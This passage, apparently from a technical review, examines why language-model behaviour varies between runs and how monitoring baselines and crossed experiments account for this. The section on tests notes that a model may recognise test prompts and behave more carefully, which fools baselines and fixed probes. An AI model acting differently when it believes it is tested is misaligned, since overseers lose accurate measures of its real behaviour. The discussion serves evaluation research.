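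Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured how much token probabilities vary between runs. They ran four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of processor, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. Each test question shared a batch with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other questions, and they repeated every configuration 50 times. They compared the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens at each step until any run produced a different token. For about 90% of these tokens, the probability varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, while for about 1% the variation reached 5%.

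The large shifts affected tokens with probabilities from about 0.2 to 0.8, because of how softmax converts scores into probabilities. With two possible tokens, a small change in the difference between their scores changes the probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If rounding moves the difference by 0.04, a probability of 50% becomes 51%, but 99% becomes only 99.04%. This explanation requires the scores themselves to vary about equally for likely and unlikely tokens, and Fu and colleagues found that they did. The variation grew with batch size but hardly differed between processors or models, including four sizes of Gemma 3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. All the prompts were English exam questions and every model ran on a single processor, so larger services may vary more.

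Small shifts in token probabilities from rounding have little effect on a rate measured at an ordinary temperature. Moving a token's probability from 50% to 51% changes the draw only one time in a hundred, and sampling already passes over that token about half the time. At temperature zero, rounding changes the answer only where the two most likely tokens are almost tied.

Batching seldom changes whether a model refuses. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) sent the same prompts to three small models under different batch conditions. An automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the results on ordinary knowledge questions, which suggested that batching affects safety in particular. Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent changes and judged 17 genuine. Most of the others were refusals with new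 wording that the scorer had misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. In a wider comparison of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and safety results changed about as often as the others. Even if all the changes had gone in one direction, these rates are too low to explain the chat assistant's six-point fall in refusals.

Kadadekar also took 55 cases in which the score had changed and reran them on one machine. The score changed again in 22 cases with standard software and in none with *batch-invariant* software, which keeps the order of additions the same whatever the batch size. This is good evidence that the order of additions caused the changes, although the models were small and only one person checked the answers. Batch-invariant software is slow. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a substantial loss of speed when one request in a batch of eleven needs repeatable output and the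 server has to run all eleven in that mode. It suggests that this is why operators largely reserve repeatable output for debugging and verification.

### What the server remembers

Other requests can affect an answer through *prefix caching* as well as batching. When two requests begin with the same text, a server usually keeps its intermediate results from the first and reuses them for the second. This saves a lot of computation for agents, which send their whole history to the model at every step, but it can also change the order of the additions.

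*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes a test of this effect on 80 tasks that required several rounds of tool use. The server handled one request at a time at temperature zero, so neither batching nor sampling could affect the results. With caching off, repeated runs matched in every token and every probability. With caching on, Qwen2.5-7B departed from its uncached behaviour in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with a compressed 4-bit version, which people often use when they run models on their own machines. Near-ties between tokens were only slightly more common in compressed models, but caching changed token scores by much larger amounts in those models, so it more often changed which of the nearly tied tokens scored highest.

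The outcome also depended on what the server had done before. With the 4-bit model and the server's default settings, between 20.0% and 28.7% of tasks differed from one run to the next, depending on the order in which the tasks arrived. When the experimenters restored the cache to its earlier state, each run repeated exactly. Predicting the outcome therefore required knowing the state of the cache, which the request does not contain.

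In a separate test on school mathematics problems, caching turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. A monitor would detect many changes if it compared exact texts but none if it tracked accuracy.

### How people word a prompt

Users rarely send exactly the same prompt twice. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the wording changes but the right answer stays the same. They altered the questions in eight standard tests by adding typos, splitting words, inserting quotation marks or irrelevant context, and paraphrasing. They then tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on the altered questions.

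On six multiple-choice tests, the most damaging change to individual words, such as adding typos, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 6.5 percentage points and that of GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, by 9.3. Typos alone lowered Claude's score by about two points on one of the tests. Paraphrasing the questions lowered most models' scores much less, perhaps because another language model wrote the paraphrases and tidied up the questions in the process. When Claude reasoned step by step, its average loss from word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

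Romanou and colleagues also split the variance of each model's results into two parts. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

variance of Y = variance between questions + average variance within a question.

The variance between questions is large when some questions are consistently easier than others, and the variance within questions is large when the model answers the same question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another. Suppose a model gets question A right in all four of its wordings and question B right in two of four. It is right 75% of the time, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The questions' averages are 1 and 0.5, so the variance between them is 0.0625. The variance is zero within question A and 0.25 within question B, which averages to 0.125. Two thirds of the total variance is therefore within questions.

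In the actual results, this share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. Both figures overstate the effect of wording, because the researchers ran each version only once. If the model got question B right twice and wrong twice, the wording may have made the difference, or the model may be unreliable on that question. Separating the two would require running each wording several times and subtracting the variance between identical runs. The same check matters in tests of honesty or flattery, where a change after rewording means little unless it exceeds the spread among repeats of the original prompt. The share also depends on which changes the researchers chose to make, so it can't establish how much the wording of ordinary users matters.

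Differences in wording largely cancel out in an average over thousands of users, but not when an application adds the same text to every prompt and its developers then edit that text. Anthropic made this kind of edit when it added an instruction for its coding assistant to be brief.

### The effect of earlier messages

A prompt usually arrives in the middle of a conversation, and the earlier messages can affect the answer even when they concern something else. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this on yes-or-no judgments of the kind companies now give to language models: whether code is ready for use, whether a comment is acceptable and whether a meal is healthy. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged 63 items, each either in a new conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier judgments. The earlier judgments were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly divided. Temkit repeated each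 combination ten times at a temperature of 1 and collected 84,088 responses.

In 15.3% of the combinations, the most common answer differed from the one in a new conversation. The figure was 29% for code and 6% for meals. Some of these changes must be due to sampling, since each comparison is based on ten answers, but in new conversations about 97% of repeated answers agreed. The effect was roughly twice as strong on items the model had initially been unsure about. An evenly divided history also changed the answers.

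The direction of the effect is less certain. Temkit concludes that a history of "no" makes the next "no" more likely, but by the paper's own formula, the scores for those conversations mean that "no" became less common. A follow-up measured the probability of "yes" directly in GPT-4.1 Nano and found that both kinds of history raised it. It is safer to conclude only that earlier judgments change later ones.

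In the main experiment, five earlier judgments had about the same effect as fifty, so an operator cannot assume that short conversations are free of the effect. In the follow-up, a small Llama model shifted further after fifty, so the effect may not level off so early in every model.

This also matters for the monitor if it uses a language model to label responses. If the model labels a week's responses in one long conversation, it may label the same response differently depending on what came before. Temkit recommends a new conversation for each response, which costs more but removes the problem.

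### Long agent runs

Small differences have more chances to arise and more time to grow in an agent. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's work as a loop in which the model produces text, the scaffold turns it into an action such as a search or a file edit, and the result is added to the context for the next step. One different token can lead to a different action, and so to different results. The same action can also return different results if a web page or database has changed since the last run.

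Two runs are more likely to diverge the longer they are. If rounding changes one token in 10,000, a 1,000-token answer has about a 10% chance of containing a change, while a 20,000-token agent run has an 86% chance.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores vary between repeated runs on 500 software faults from SWE-bench Verified. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times, for a total of 60,000 agent runs. Within a combination, the best and worst overall scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved between 21.4% and 26.4% of the tasks with one scaffold at its recommended temperature. At temperature zero the range was just as wide, from 19.8% to 25.2%.

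Chance on individual tasks is enough to explain a spread of this size. If Qwen3-32B had a 23.9% chance of solving each task, its score on 500 tasks would have a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The observed figure was 1.4 points. It should be below 1.9 because a model always solves some tasks and never solves others.

Results on single tasks vary much more than the averages do. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for programming, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt with one scaffold. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so it solved more than a third of the tasks on some attempts but not others. If every failure on a previously solved task counted as an anomaly, this agent would trigger alarms frequently.

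The runs usually diverged almost at once. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, half of all pairs of runs had diverged by the fifth token at a temperature of 1, and by the 56th at a temperature of zero. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a fault in Django, a toolkit for building websites. One continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first then searched a single file and later put its new code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the fault. Neither phrase was unusual or a sign of trouble, so finding the first difference between the runs would not have helped a monitor.

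To detect a real change of δ points between two agents whose scores have a standard deviation of σ, the number of full test runs needed for each agent is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ².

The two constants stand for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the change. With the typical σ of 1.5 points, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point change takes 9 runs per agent and detecting a one-point change takes 36. Their scaffolds kept each run's full history, but many agents in use shorten or summarise theirs, and the experiment does not show how much variation that adds.

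### A changing mix of tasks

All the variation described so far can appear within a single day. The mix of users and tasks usually changes more slowly, over weeks or months. The growth in copyright requests that could explain the chat assistant's fall in refusals would be one such change. If that six-point fall were spread over half a year, refusals would drop by an average of less than a quarter of a point a week, and no single week would look strange.

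With two kinds of task, the change in the average is

change in share × difference between the two rates,

or 0.125 × 48 = 6 points in the assistant's case. The mix therefore matters most for behaviour that differs greatly between tasks. If the assistant refused both kinds of request equally often, no change in the mix could move the average.

A change in the mix of tasks can also hide a fault. Suppose a company's agent asks for confirmation before 4% of its actions when it edits documents and before 20% when it manages servers. If a tenth of its actions concern servers, it asks before 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20% = 5.6% of all actions. Now suppose the share of server work grows to 25%, while a fault cuts the confirmation rate for this riskier work by about half, to 10.4%. The overall rate is still 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 10.4% = 5.6%.

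Measuring each kind of task separately avoids this problem. If a single figure is necessary, the rates can be combined using the same task shares throughout. This works less well when the tasks within a category change. If "managing servers" meant restarting them in January and deleting old data by June, the agent may have good reasons to behave differently. Users also learn what a model does well and bring it more of that work, so the mix of tasks may depend partly on the model's own behaviour.

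### Why a test may not describe use

Developers often collect their first reference for normal behaviour from tests, before the model has any users. These tests tend to remove the sources of variation described above by using clean wording, new conversations and often a temperature of zero. The results vary less than behaviour in use, and their average may also be wrong.

With the simpler scaffold, for example, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at temperature zero. A developer who tested it at zero and released it at 1 would have a baseline 11 points too low. Devstral-2, the third model in that experiment, scored almost the same at both of its settings (63.5% and 63.8%), so a correction that works for one model may not work for another. Changing the scaffold can also shift the results, and separating its effect from those of the model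 and the task requires a crossed experiment.

A baseline is harder to set if the model can recognise a test. Test prompts often contain clues, such as invented company names, unusually tidy files or a temptation placed where the model is sure to find it. A model that has learned to link these clues with tests may behave more carefully when it sees them. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests when it recognises a test and 88% otherwise, and it recognises 40% of the test prompts. Its test score is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 88% = 92%, but its refusal rate in use is 88%. A monitor that used the test score as its baseline would report a four-point fall on the first day of deployment.

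Suppose the next version recognises 80% of the test prompts and is otherwise the same. Its score rises to 96%, which looks like an improvement, but its behaviour in use stays at 88%. Repeating the test would not reveal the error, since each repeat contains the same clues. A *fixed probe*, a prompt that the operator sends unchanged at intervals to check on the model, would not reveal it either if the model can tell the probe from a real request. The probe would show whether behaviour in tests had changed, but could miss a change that affected only real users.

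The most direct safeguard is to build the baseline from real requests, where privacy rules allow it, or from test prompts closely modelled on them. If the model's behaviour differs between tests and comparable real requests, the operator needs a separate baseline for each.

The table shows how quickly each source of variation acts and how an operator can hold it constant. Several of the methods follow Hydari and Iqbal's advice on replaying an agent's work.

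| Source of variation | Timescale | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Every token | Fix the sampling seed and settings, or average many answers |
| Batching and rounding | Every request, depending on server load | Use batch-invariant software, or run requests alone |
| Cached results | From one request to the next | Switch off prefix caching, or restore the cache to the same state |
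| Prompt wording | Every prompt; all prompts at once when a template changes | Use a fixed set of wordings and record template changes |
| Conversation history | Every message | Start a new conversation, or replay the same history |
| Tools and their results | Every action in an agent run; websites and data also change over days or months | Use recorded results or a saved copy of the environment |
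| Mix of users and tasks | Weeks to months | Measure each task separately and combine the rates with fixed shares |
| Test recognition | Whenever the model or the test changes | Use real or closely matched requests, and keep separate baselines for tests and use |

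## Separating the sources of variation with a crossed experiment

A single test result combines differences between copies with the variation that every copy shows in use. If a new copy refuses only 67% of dangerous requests, training may have produced a bad copy, the test may be hard for every copy, or the score may be low by chance. A *crossed experiment* can separate these explanations. The experimenter trains several copies with the same recipe, tests every copy in the same set of contexts, and repeats each test. Each pairing of a copy with a context is a *cell* containing several results.

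### The model and its four variances

The usual analysis treats each result as a sum:

y = mean + copy + context + copy-by-context + noise.

The copy effect is how far one copy's average over all contexts lies from the overall mean, and the context effect is how far one context's average over all copies lies from it. The copy-by-context effect, or *interaction*, is the variation specific to a pairing of copy and context that neither explains alone. Noise is the difference between repeats of the same test. Statisticians call this a *random-effects model* because it treats the copies and contexts as random draws from larger groups. The aim is to estimate four *variance components*, which measure how much each of the three effects and the noise vary.

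Suppose a developer tests two copies in English and Thai, twice each, and finds these refusal rates (the numbers are invented):

| | English | Thai | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 94%, 96% | 84%, 86% | 90% |
| Copy B | 92%, 94% | 66%, 68% | 80% |
| Average | 94% | 76% | 85% |

Copy B's refusal rate is 5 points below the overall mean, and the Thai average is 76%. Without an interaction, copy B would refuse 71% of the Thai requests. It refuses 67%, so the interaction in that cell is −4 points. The other three cells also differ by 4 points, up or down, from the rates expected without an interaction.

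The calculation starts from four *mean squares*. With S copies, M contexts and R repeats, they are

- MS(copy) = M × R × Σ(copy average − overall mean)² / (S − 1) = 200;
- MS(context) = S × R × Σ(context average − overall mean)² / (M − 1) = 648;
- MS(interaction) = R × Σ(interaction in each cell)² / [(S − 1)(M − 1)] = 128;
- MS(noise) = Σ(result − cell average)² / [S × M × (R − 1)] = 2.

(The divisors are one less than the number of copies, contexts or repeats because each average comes from the same data, which makes the results look slightly too close to it.) The variance components follow by subtraction:

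- noise = MS(noise) = 2;
- interaction = [MS(interaction) − MS(noise)] / R = 63;
- copy = [MS(copy) − MS(interaction)] / (M × R) = 18;
- context = [MS(context) − MS(interaction)] / (S × R) = 130.

The noise estimate needs no subtraction, because repeats differ only by chance. Each cell average comes from two noisy results, so the averages would vary a little even without an interaction, and the second formula subtracts this noise. The third subtracts both noise and interaction from the variance between copies, and the fourth does the same for contexts. The two copies' averages, 90% and 80%, have a variance of 50. Of this, 63/2 = 31.5 is interaction that did not average out over only two contexts, 2/4 = 0.5 is noise, and the remaining 18 is the copy component. Most of the ten-point gap between the copies therefore reflects how they responded to these two languages, although a real experiment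 would need many more than two copies to establish this.

The method is part of *generalizability theory*, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. Psychologists have long used the theory to analyse test scores and ratings. An examinee's mark depends partly on the questions and the examiner, much as a copy's score depends partly on the prompts and on chance. The theory also includes the *design study*, which uses the estimated components to predict how precise a larger or differently arranged experiment would be.

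### What an incomplete experiment cannot separate

Leaving out one part of the design merges some of the components:

| Missing part | Components that merge | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| Only one copy | Copy with the mean; interaction with context | Is Thai hard for every copy, or only for this one? |
| Only one context | Context with the mean; interaction with copy | Is copy B worse everywhere, or only in Thai? |
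| No repeats | Interaction with noise | Would a surprising result occur again? |

A developer who had only copy B would find that it refuses 26 points less often in Thai than in English, but couldn't know that the gap is 10 points in copy A. Many analyses of language models have the same limitation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance for a single model into a part due to the questions and a part due to random answers. Romanou and colleagues split it by question and wording, with separate rewordings for each question, but they also analyse one model at a time, so their split has no copy component either.

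Testing several copies on one benchmark has the opposite limitation. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs that differed only in their seed, all tested on the same benchmark at temperature zero. Scores varied between runs roughly twice as much as the ±3.4 points that the choice of test questions would produce. Training variation therefore mattered on that benchmark, but one overall score per run cannot show whether the same copies would do better or worse on another.

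Experimenters are most tempted to leave out the repeats because one result per cell already fills the table. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) warns that "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". Without repeats, the developer in the refusal example would see that copy B did badly in Thai but couldn't tell whether this was a lasting weakness or an unlucky batch of answers.

### Thirty copies on sixty-four maps

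In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) ran the full design with agents small enough to train on a laptop. Each agent moves around a grid of 7 × 7 squares, sees only the 5 × 5 squares in front of it, and has 32 steps to pick up a red ball. Reveron-Fonseca trained 30 copies of an agent with memory and 30 of one without, tested every copy on the same 64 new maps, and replayed each map three times without changing the weights. An attempt scores 1 if the agent gets the ball and 0 otherwise.

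The memory-free agents succeeded in about 59% of attempts, with these variance components:

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed (copy) | 0.0032 | 6 points |
| Map (context) | 0.0911 | 30 points |
| Seed-by-map (interaction) | 0.0184 | 14 points |
| Noise | 0.1313 | 36 points |

Noise is the largest component because a single attempt can only succeed or fail. A copy's test score is an average over 64 maps, however, which removes much of the noise. When all copies face the same M maps R times each, the variance between their scores is

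copy + interaction/M + noise/(M × R).

The map component doesn't add to the variance between the copies' scores, because a hard map lowers every copy's score. With one attempt per map, the three remaining terms are 0.0032, 0.0184/64 = 0.0003 and 0.1313/64 = 0.0021. They sum to 0.0055, and 37% of that is noise from the evaluation. If the other 63% comes from real differences between copies, two evaluations of the same copies should have a correlation of about 0.63. The observed correlation was 0.70, which is reasonably close. Three attempts per map would reduce the noise share to about 16%.

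When the claim concerns maps outside the test, the variance must include the map component again. This adds 0.0911/64 = 0.0014, equivalent to a standard deviation of nearly 4 points. Only using more maps, not training more copies, can reduce this contribution.

A yes-or-no summary was much noisier. Under Reveron-Fonseca's rule, an agent had acquired the task once it succeeded on at least 75% of 32 practice maps at two checks in a row. Of the 30 copies with memory, 26 acquired the task, while none of the memory-free copies did. Replaying the saved versions of the copies with memory changed the result for 8 of the 30, and noise made up 76% of the result's variance. Because 24 successes out of 32 is a pass and 23 is a fail, one lucky attempt can decide the result for a copy near the threshold. The rule also discards how far each copy was from the threshold. The 76% is a rough estimate, since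 the data were compatible with no real difference between the copies.

To detect a ten-point difference between the two kinds of agent, an experimenter would need 11 pairs of copies when comparing success rates, but 93 when comparing verdicts. A monitor that records only whether a model passed a safety test loses information in the same way.

These agents have a few thousand parameters and learned one task with one training algorithm, so the numbers can't be applied to language models, although the method can. Even for the same memory-free copies, the noise share rose from 37% to 75% when success was averaged over training instead of measured at the end, because the copies had learned at almost the same pace.

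### Different models in different scaffolds

The best-known commercial models each come from a single training run, so experiments on them usually cross different models with contexts. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick, and analysed 60,112 responses. The models answered either directly or through one of three scaffolds. ReAct lets a model alternate between reasoning and using simple tools, a multi-agent scaffold has a second instance criticise the first answer, and map-reduce splits a question into parts, sends them to separate calls and combines the answers. Four safety tests covered social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions) and whether the model refused the right requests.

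Averaged over models and tests, 75.9% of answers were safe when the model answered directly, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Part of the loss under map-reduce may be a measurement artefact, because most of the calls that answered parts of a question were not given the multiple-choice options. In a separate experiment, replacing multiple choice with open answers changed the scores by about 5 to 20 points on four of five sets of questions. The scoring method changed too, so the model's behaviour may have changed by less than that. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped to build the testing software, but leaving it out of the analysis only reduced the loss under map-reduce from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

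The averages hid large interactions between model and scaffold. Map-reduce raised the average score on the sycophancy test by only 0.4 points, but it lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

Gringras also calculated the overall size of the model-by-test interaction. It explained 1.9% of the variance in single responses, compared with 15.1% for the choice of test and 0.5% for the scaffold. A second analysis used the average score in each cell, with five models because one had no usable results on the sycophancy test. There the interaction made up about 58.8% of the total random variance. The two figures are shares of different totals. The first total includes the variation between responses within a cell and the differences in average score between tests. The second excludes the variation within cells. It must also exclude the differences between tests, because otherwise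 the interaction's share could not be so large.

The second analysis also gave a *generalizability coefficient*, which estimates how far the differences between models would persist with a fresh choice of scaffolds and tests. For four setups (the direct one and three scaffolds) and four tests, the standard formula is

G = model / (model + model-by-scaffold/4 + model-by-test/4 + remainder/16),

where each term is a variance and the remainder combines the three-way interaction with noise. G is 1 if the models would keep their relative positions exactly and 0 if their differences depend entirely on the scaffolds and tests. Gringras obtained 0.251. The variance between models was about 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 points, so a coefficient of 0.251 implies an error of about 4.5 points from the choice of scaffolds and tests. By this estimate, the models' average scores depended more on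 how Gringras tested them than on lasting differences between the models.

However, the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.000 to 0.879. *Ask Which, Not How Good* explains why such uncertainty can remain even in a large experiment. The error components can be estimated from tens of thousands of results, but the estimate of variance between systems depends on the number of systems minus one, which is four here. If the models followed a bell curve, the true variance could be anywhere from about a third of the estimate to eight times as large. The coefficient also rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy test and fell to zero in the data before exclusions. The experiment therefore does not establish whether one overall safety score is reliable, which is reason enough not to base a release decision on that score.

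Gringras crossed models from several companies, so the model component includes the differences between those companies' data and methods. It therefore cannot be used to estimate the rerun spread. The interactions may also be larger than they would be between reruns of one training recipe.

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used the same theory to study what models appear to prefer, for example about being shut down. The experiment combined eight models, five prompt formats and 15 outcomes, with five repeats. In the part of the data complete enough to analyse, 87.6% of the variance that distinguished one model from another changed with the prompt format. The coefficient was 0.348, and Hung's design study predicted that doubling the repeats would raise it only to 0.378, while doubling the formats would raise it to 0.516. This was a single-author project from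 a short research sprint, but it illustrates why repeating the same prompt helps little when the main problem is the interaction between model and prompt format.

### Why one number cannot describe an unusual copy

In the refusal example, copy B refuses 2 points less often than copy A in English and 18 points less often in Thai, so how unusual copy B is depends on the language. Its average across the two languages is 10 points lower, but that figure doesn't describe either language and would change if the developer added a third.

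An alarm threshold has to use a measure of spread that matches the number of contexts the comparison covers. The standard deviation of true results across copies is √(copy + interaction) in one randomly chosen context and √copy for averages over very many contexts. For the memory-free agents, these are 15 points and 6 points. A copy whose true success rate is 12 points below the average for its recipe would therefore be ordinary on one map but clearly unusual over hundreds of maps.

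The interaction also matters in language models that share a recipe. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, compared how often models with a billion parameters refused each of about 3,200 prompts designed to get round refusals. They corrected for noise in the answers. The refusal rates correlated at 0.984 when two models came from the same pretraining run and only their later safety training differed in seed. For separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. If the copies vary equally across prompts, this correlation equals

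prompt / (prompt + interaction),

so the interaction made up about 19% of the variance across prompts, excluding noise. The corresponding figure for the memory-free agents and their maps is 17%, although the similarity may be a coincidence.

The data mattered more for how often a model refused overall. Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in this rate to the training data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the seed of the safety training. The intervals around these shares are wide. As with Jordan's image classifiers, copies with equal overall rates can still differ on individual prompts.

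An interaction component is also an average over cells, so it can hide a severe fault in one context. If a copy behaves normally in 63 contexts but its rate is 40 percentage points too low in the 64th, the fault adds about 0.40²/64 = 0.0025 to the copy's average squared interaction. That is less than a seventh of the 0.0184 that the memory-free agents already showed. The developer should therefore check individual cells too, but in a table of 30 copies and 64 maps, about 87 of the 1,920 cells would lie more than two standard deviations from their expected values by chance alone.

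### Where the assumptions fail

The statistical model treats the contexts as a random sample of all those that matter. Researchers can draw training seeds at random, but they usually choose the contexts themselves. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), for example, treats three prompt styles as a sample of the strategies in common use. Three styles give little information about a fourth, and none if the fourth is of a different kind. Testing copies only in short English conversations can produce a small, precise estimate of the interaction component that gives no information about long agent runs in Thai.

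When the listed contexts are the only ones of interest, the analyst can treat them as fixed. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test questions and prompt wordings as random, but models and temperatures as fixed because researchers choose them on purpose. Leaving a source out altogether, however, is a mistake. In Messing's simulations, error bars that ignored the choice of prompt and judge became less trustworthy as the number of questions grew, because more questions shrink the error bars but don't reduce the error from using one prompt or one judge. In a safety test with 141 items and three judging models, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating, and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. An experimenter who uses a language model to label the answers should therefore include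 several judges.

The effects must also be independent. If 100 prompts consist of ten in each of ten languages, and a copy's weaknesses depend only on the language, the experiment has only ten independent contexts, so dividing the interaction by 100 understates its contribution tenfold. Repeats that reuse a server's cache may agree more than separate requests would, which would make the noise look too small. In the grid experiment, the copies shared random numbers on each map in a given replay. If this made chance affect the copies in similar ways, the formulas would overstate the noise between copies and understate the interaction.

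Copies fine-tuned from one pretrained model can show how much fine-tuning varies, but they all inherit the chance effects of the same pretraining run, so they are not independent copies of the full recipe. Chang and colleagues' correlations suggest that leaving out pretraining variation can be a serious omission, since nearly all the disagreement between their models appeared only when the pretraining run changed.

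Refusals and successes are yes-or-no outcomes, which violates the assumption that noise is equally large everywhere. An outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% but 0.02 at 98%, so a single noise component will be too small for some contexts and too large for others.

Percentages can also create an apparent interaction. Suppose copy B's odds of refusing are half those of copy A in every context. Copy B then refuses 33% of the time where copy A refuses 50%, a gap of 17 points, and 96% of the time where copy A refuses 98%, a gap of 2 points. The gap changes with context even though the odds differ by the same factor, so the percentages show an interaction. A statistical model that uses log-odds avoids this. When Messing made that change in an analysis of multiple-choice questions, the main conclusion held. The share of variation due to differences between questions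 hardly moved (72.2% to 71.4%), but the share due to prompts more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.1%.

The subtractions can give a negative variance, which analysts usually report as zero. Hung obtained a negative model component for four of the 15 outcomes. The experiment could not distinguish differences between the models from noise on those outcomes, but this is not evidence that the models behave alike. Chance can also inflate a share. Hung simulated 200 experiments in which the prompt format had no effect, and the estimated share due to format still averaged 27.8%. The observed 87.6% is far above that, but a share of 30% would not have been evidence that format had an effect.

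Finally, the simple formulas need a result in every cell. Hung's data lacked 158 of 3,000 results, all from three models, which the analysis had to leave out. One of them was Claude, which had refused 18.4% of the questions. Such gaps are a particular problem when studying anomalies, because a refusal, a crash or an endless answer may be the very behaviour the experiment was meant to find. More flexible estimation methods can handle empty cells, but they can still mislead if the reason for a gap is related to the missing result. Recording each failure as its own outcome and analysing how often it occurs in each cell is safer.

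## Estimating training variation from one or a few copies

A crossed experiment needs several copies, but the developer of a large model usually has only one. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used about 23,000 GPU hours to train even 20 small models, with a billion parameters each, and they call doing the same with large models too expensive. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) relies on the small Pythia copies because its authors knew of no other public set of repeated pretraining runs with saved intermediate versions. The *rerun spread*, or how far apart copies of the same recipe lie on a given measure, is therefore usually unknown for the largest models.

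### A project that did its reruns last

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* describes an attempt to get models to reason in Greek. When fine-tuning did not improve accuracy, the researchers blamed their training data and built five more datasets, none of which helped. They then trained one configuration three times with different seeds, and the copies scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range exceeded every difference between datasets and recipes they had been trying to explain, and they dropped five conclusions they had already written down.

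The usual error bar of ±3.4 points reflects the choice of questions and does not measure variation between copies. If it is a 95% margin, it corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.7 points, whereas the three copies had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

Three copies were enough to show that the spread was large, but too few to estimate it precisely. The 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Assuming a standard deviation of 4.4 points, the researchers calculated that they would need about 11 copies of each recipe to detect their largest difference (6.3 points) reliably, and about 40 to detect one of 3.2 points. They could not afford either. They could still detect one accuracy difference, a 6.9-point effect linked to a second phase of training, because they could estimate it from 15 separately trained models. Developers who have already trained many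 variants can sometimes use them as repeated runs in this way, without training more models.

The spread also depended on the measure. The length of the copies' reasoning varied only from 132 to 152 words, but the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. In other projects, copies hardly differ. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that accuracy varied by 0.3 points over three training runs, about as much as it varied over repeated tests of a single model.

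### Three training methods and their reruns

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, asked whether fine-tuning moves a model further from its starting point than two fine-tuned copies lie from each other. They compared the models' internal activity, not their answers. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks this activity down into thousands of features, identified which features were active in two layers as the model read 500 passages of general text. For each model, the researchers listed the 10,000 strongest links between features that were active together. The distance between two models is then

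1 − (links on both lists) / (links on either list).

A distance of 0.06 means that about 300 of the 10,000 links differ.

All the models started from Qwen3-1.7B and learned to call software functions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour the better of two answers. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. GRPO training was light, at 100 to 300 steps.

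| Method | Steps | Distance between reruns | Distance from the starting model | Models outside the spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 29 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO | 12 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO | 29 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO | 60 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| Light GRPO | 100–300 | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

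A model counts as outside the spread of reruns if it is further from the starting model than any two reruns are from each other. The SFT reruns were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, more than half their distance from the starting model (0.057 to 0.061). A researcher with a single SFT model might therefore attribute to the training data many changes that another seed would not reproduce. Even so, every SFT model was clearly outside the spread, including in a larger set of 20 reruns and in four reruns on Llama-3.1-8B. The DPO models were at the edge of the spread, and the light GRPO models were inside it.

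Training can affect a model that still lies inside the spread. One model's accuracy on 100 function-calling tasks rose from 53% to about 89% after GRPO training, though an earlier analysis had placed the model inside the spread. The internal measure used general text, so it may have missed changes that appear only on such tasks.

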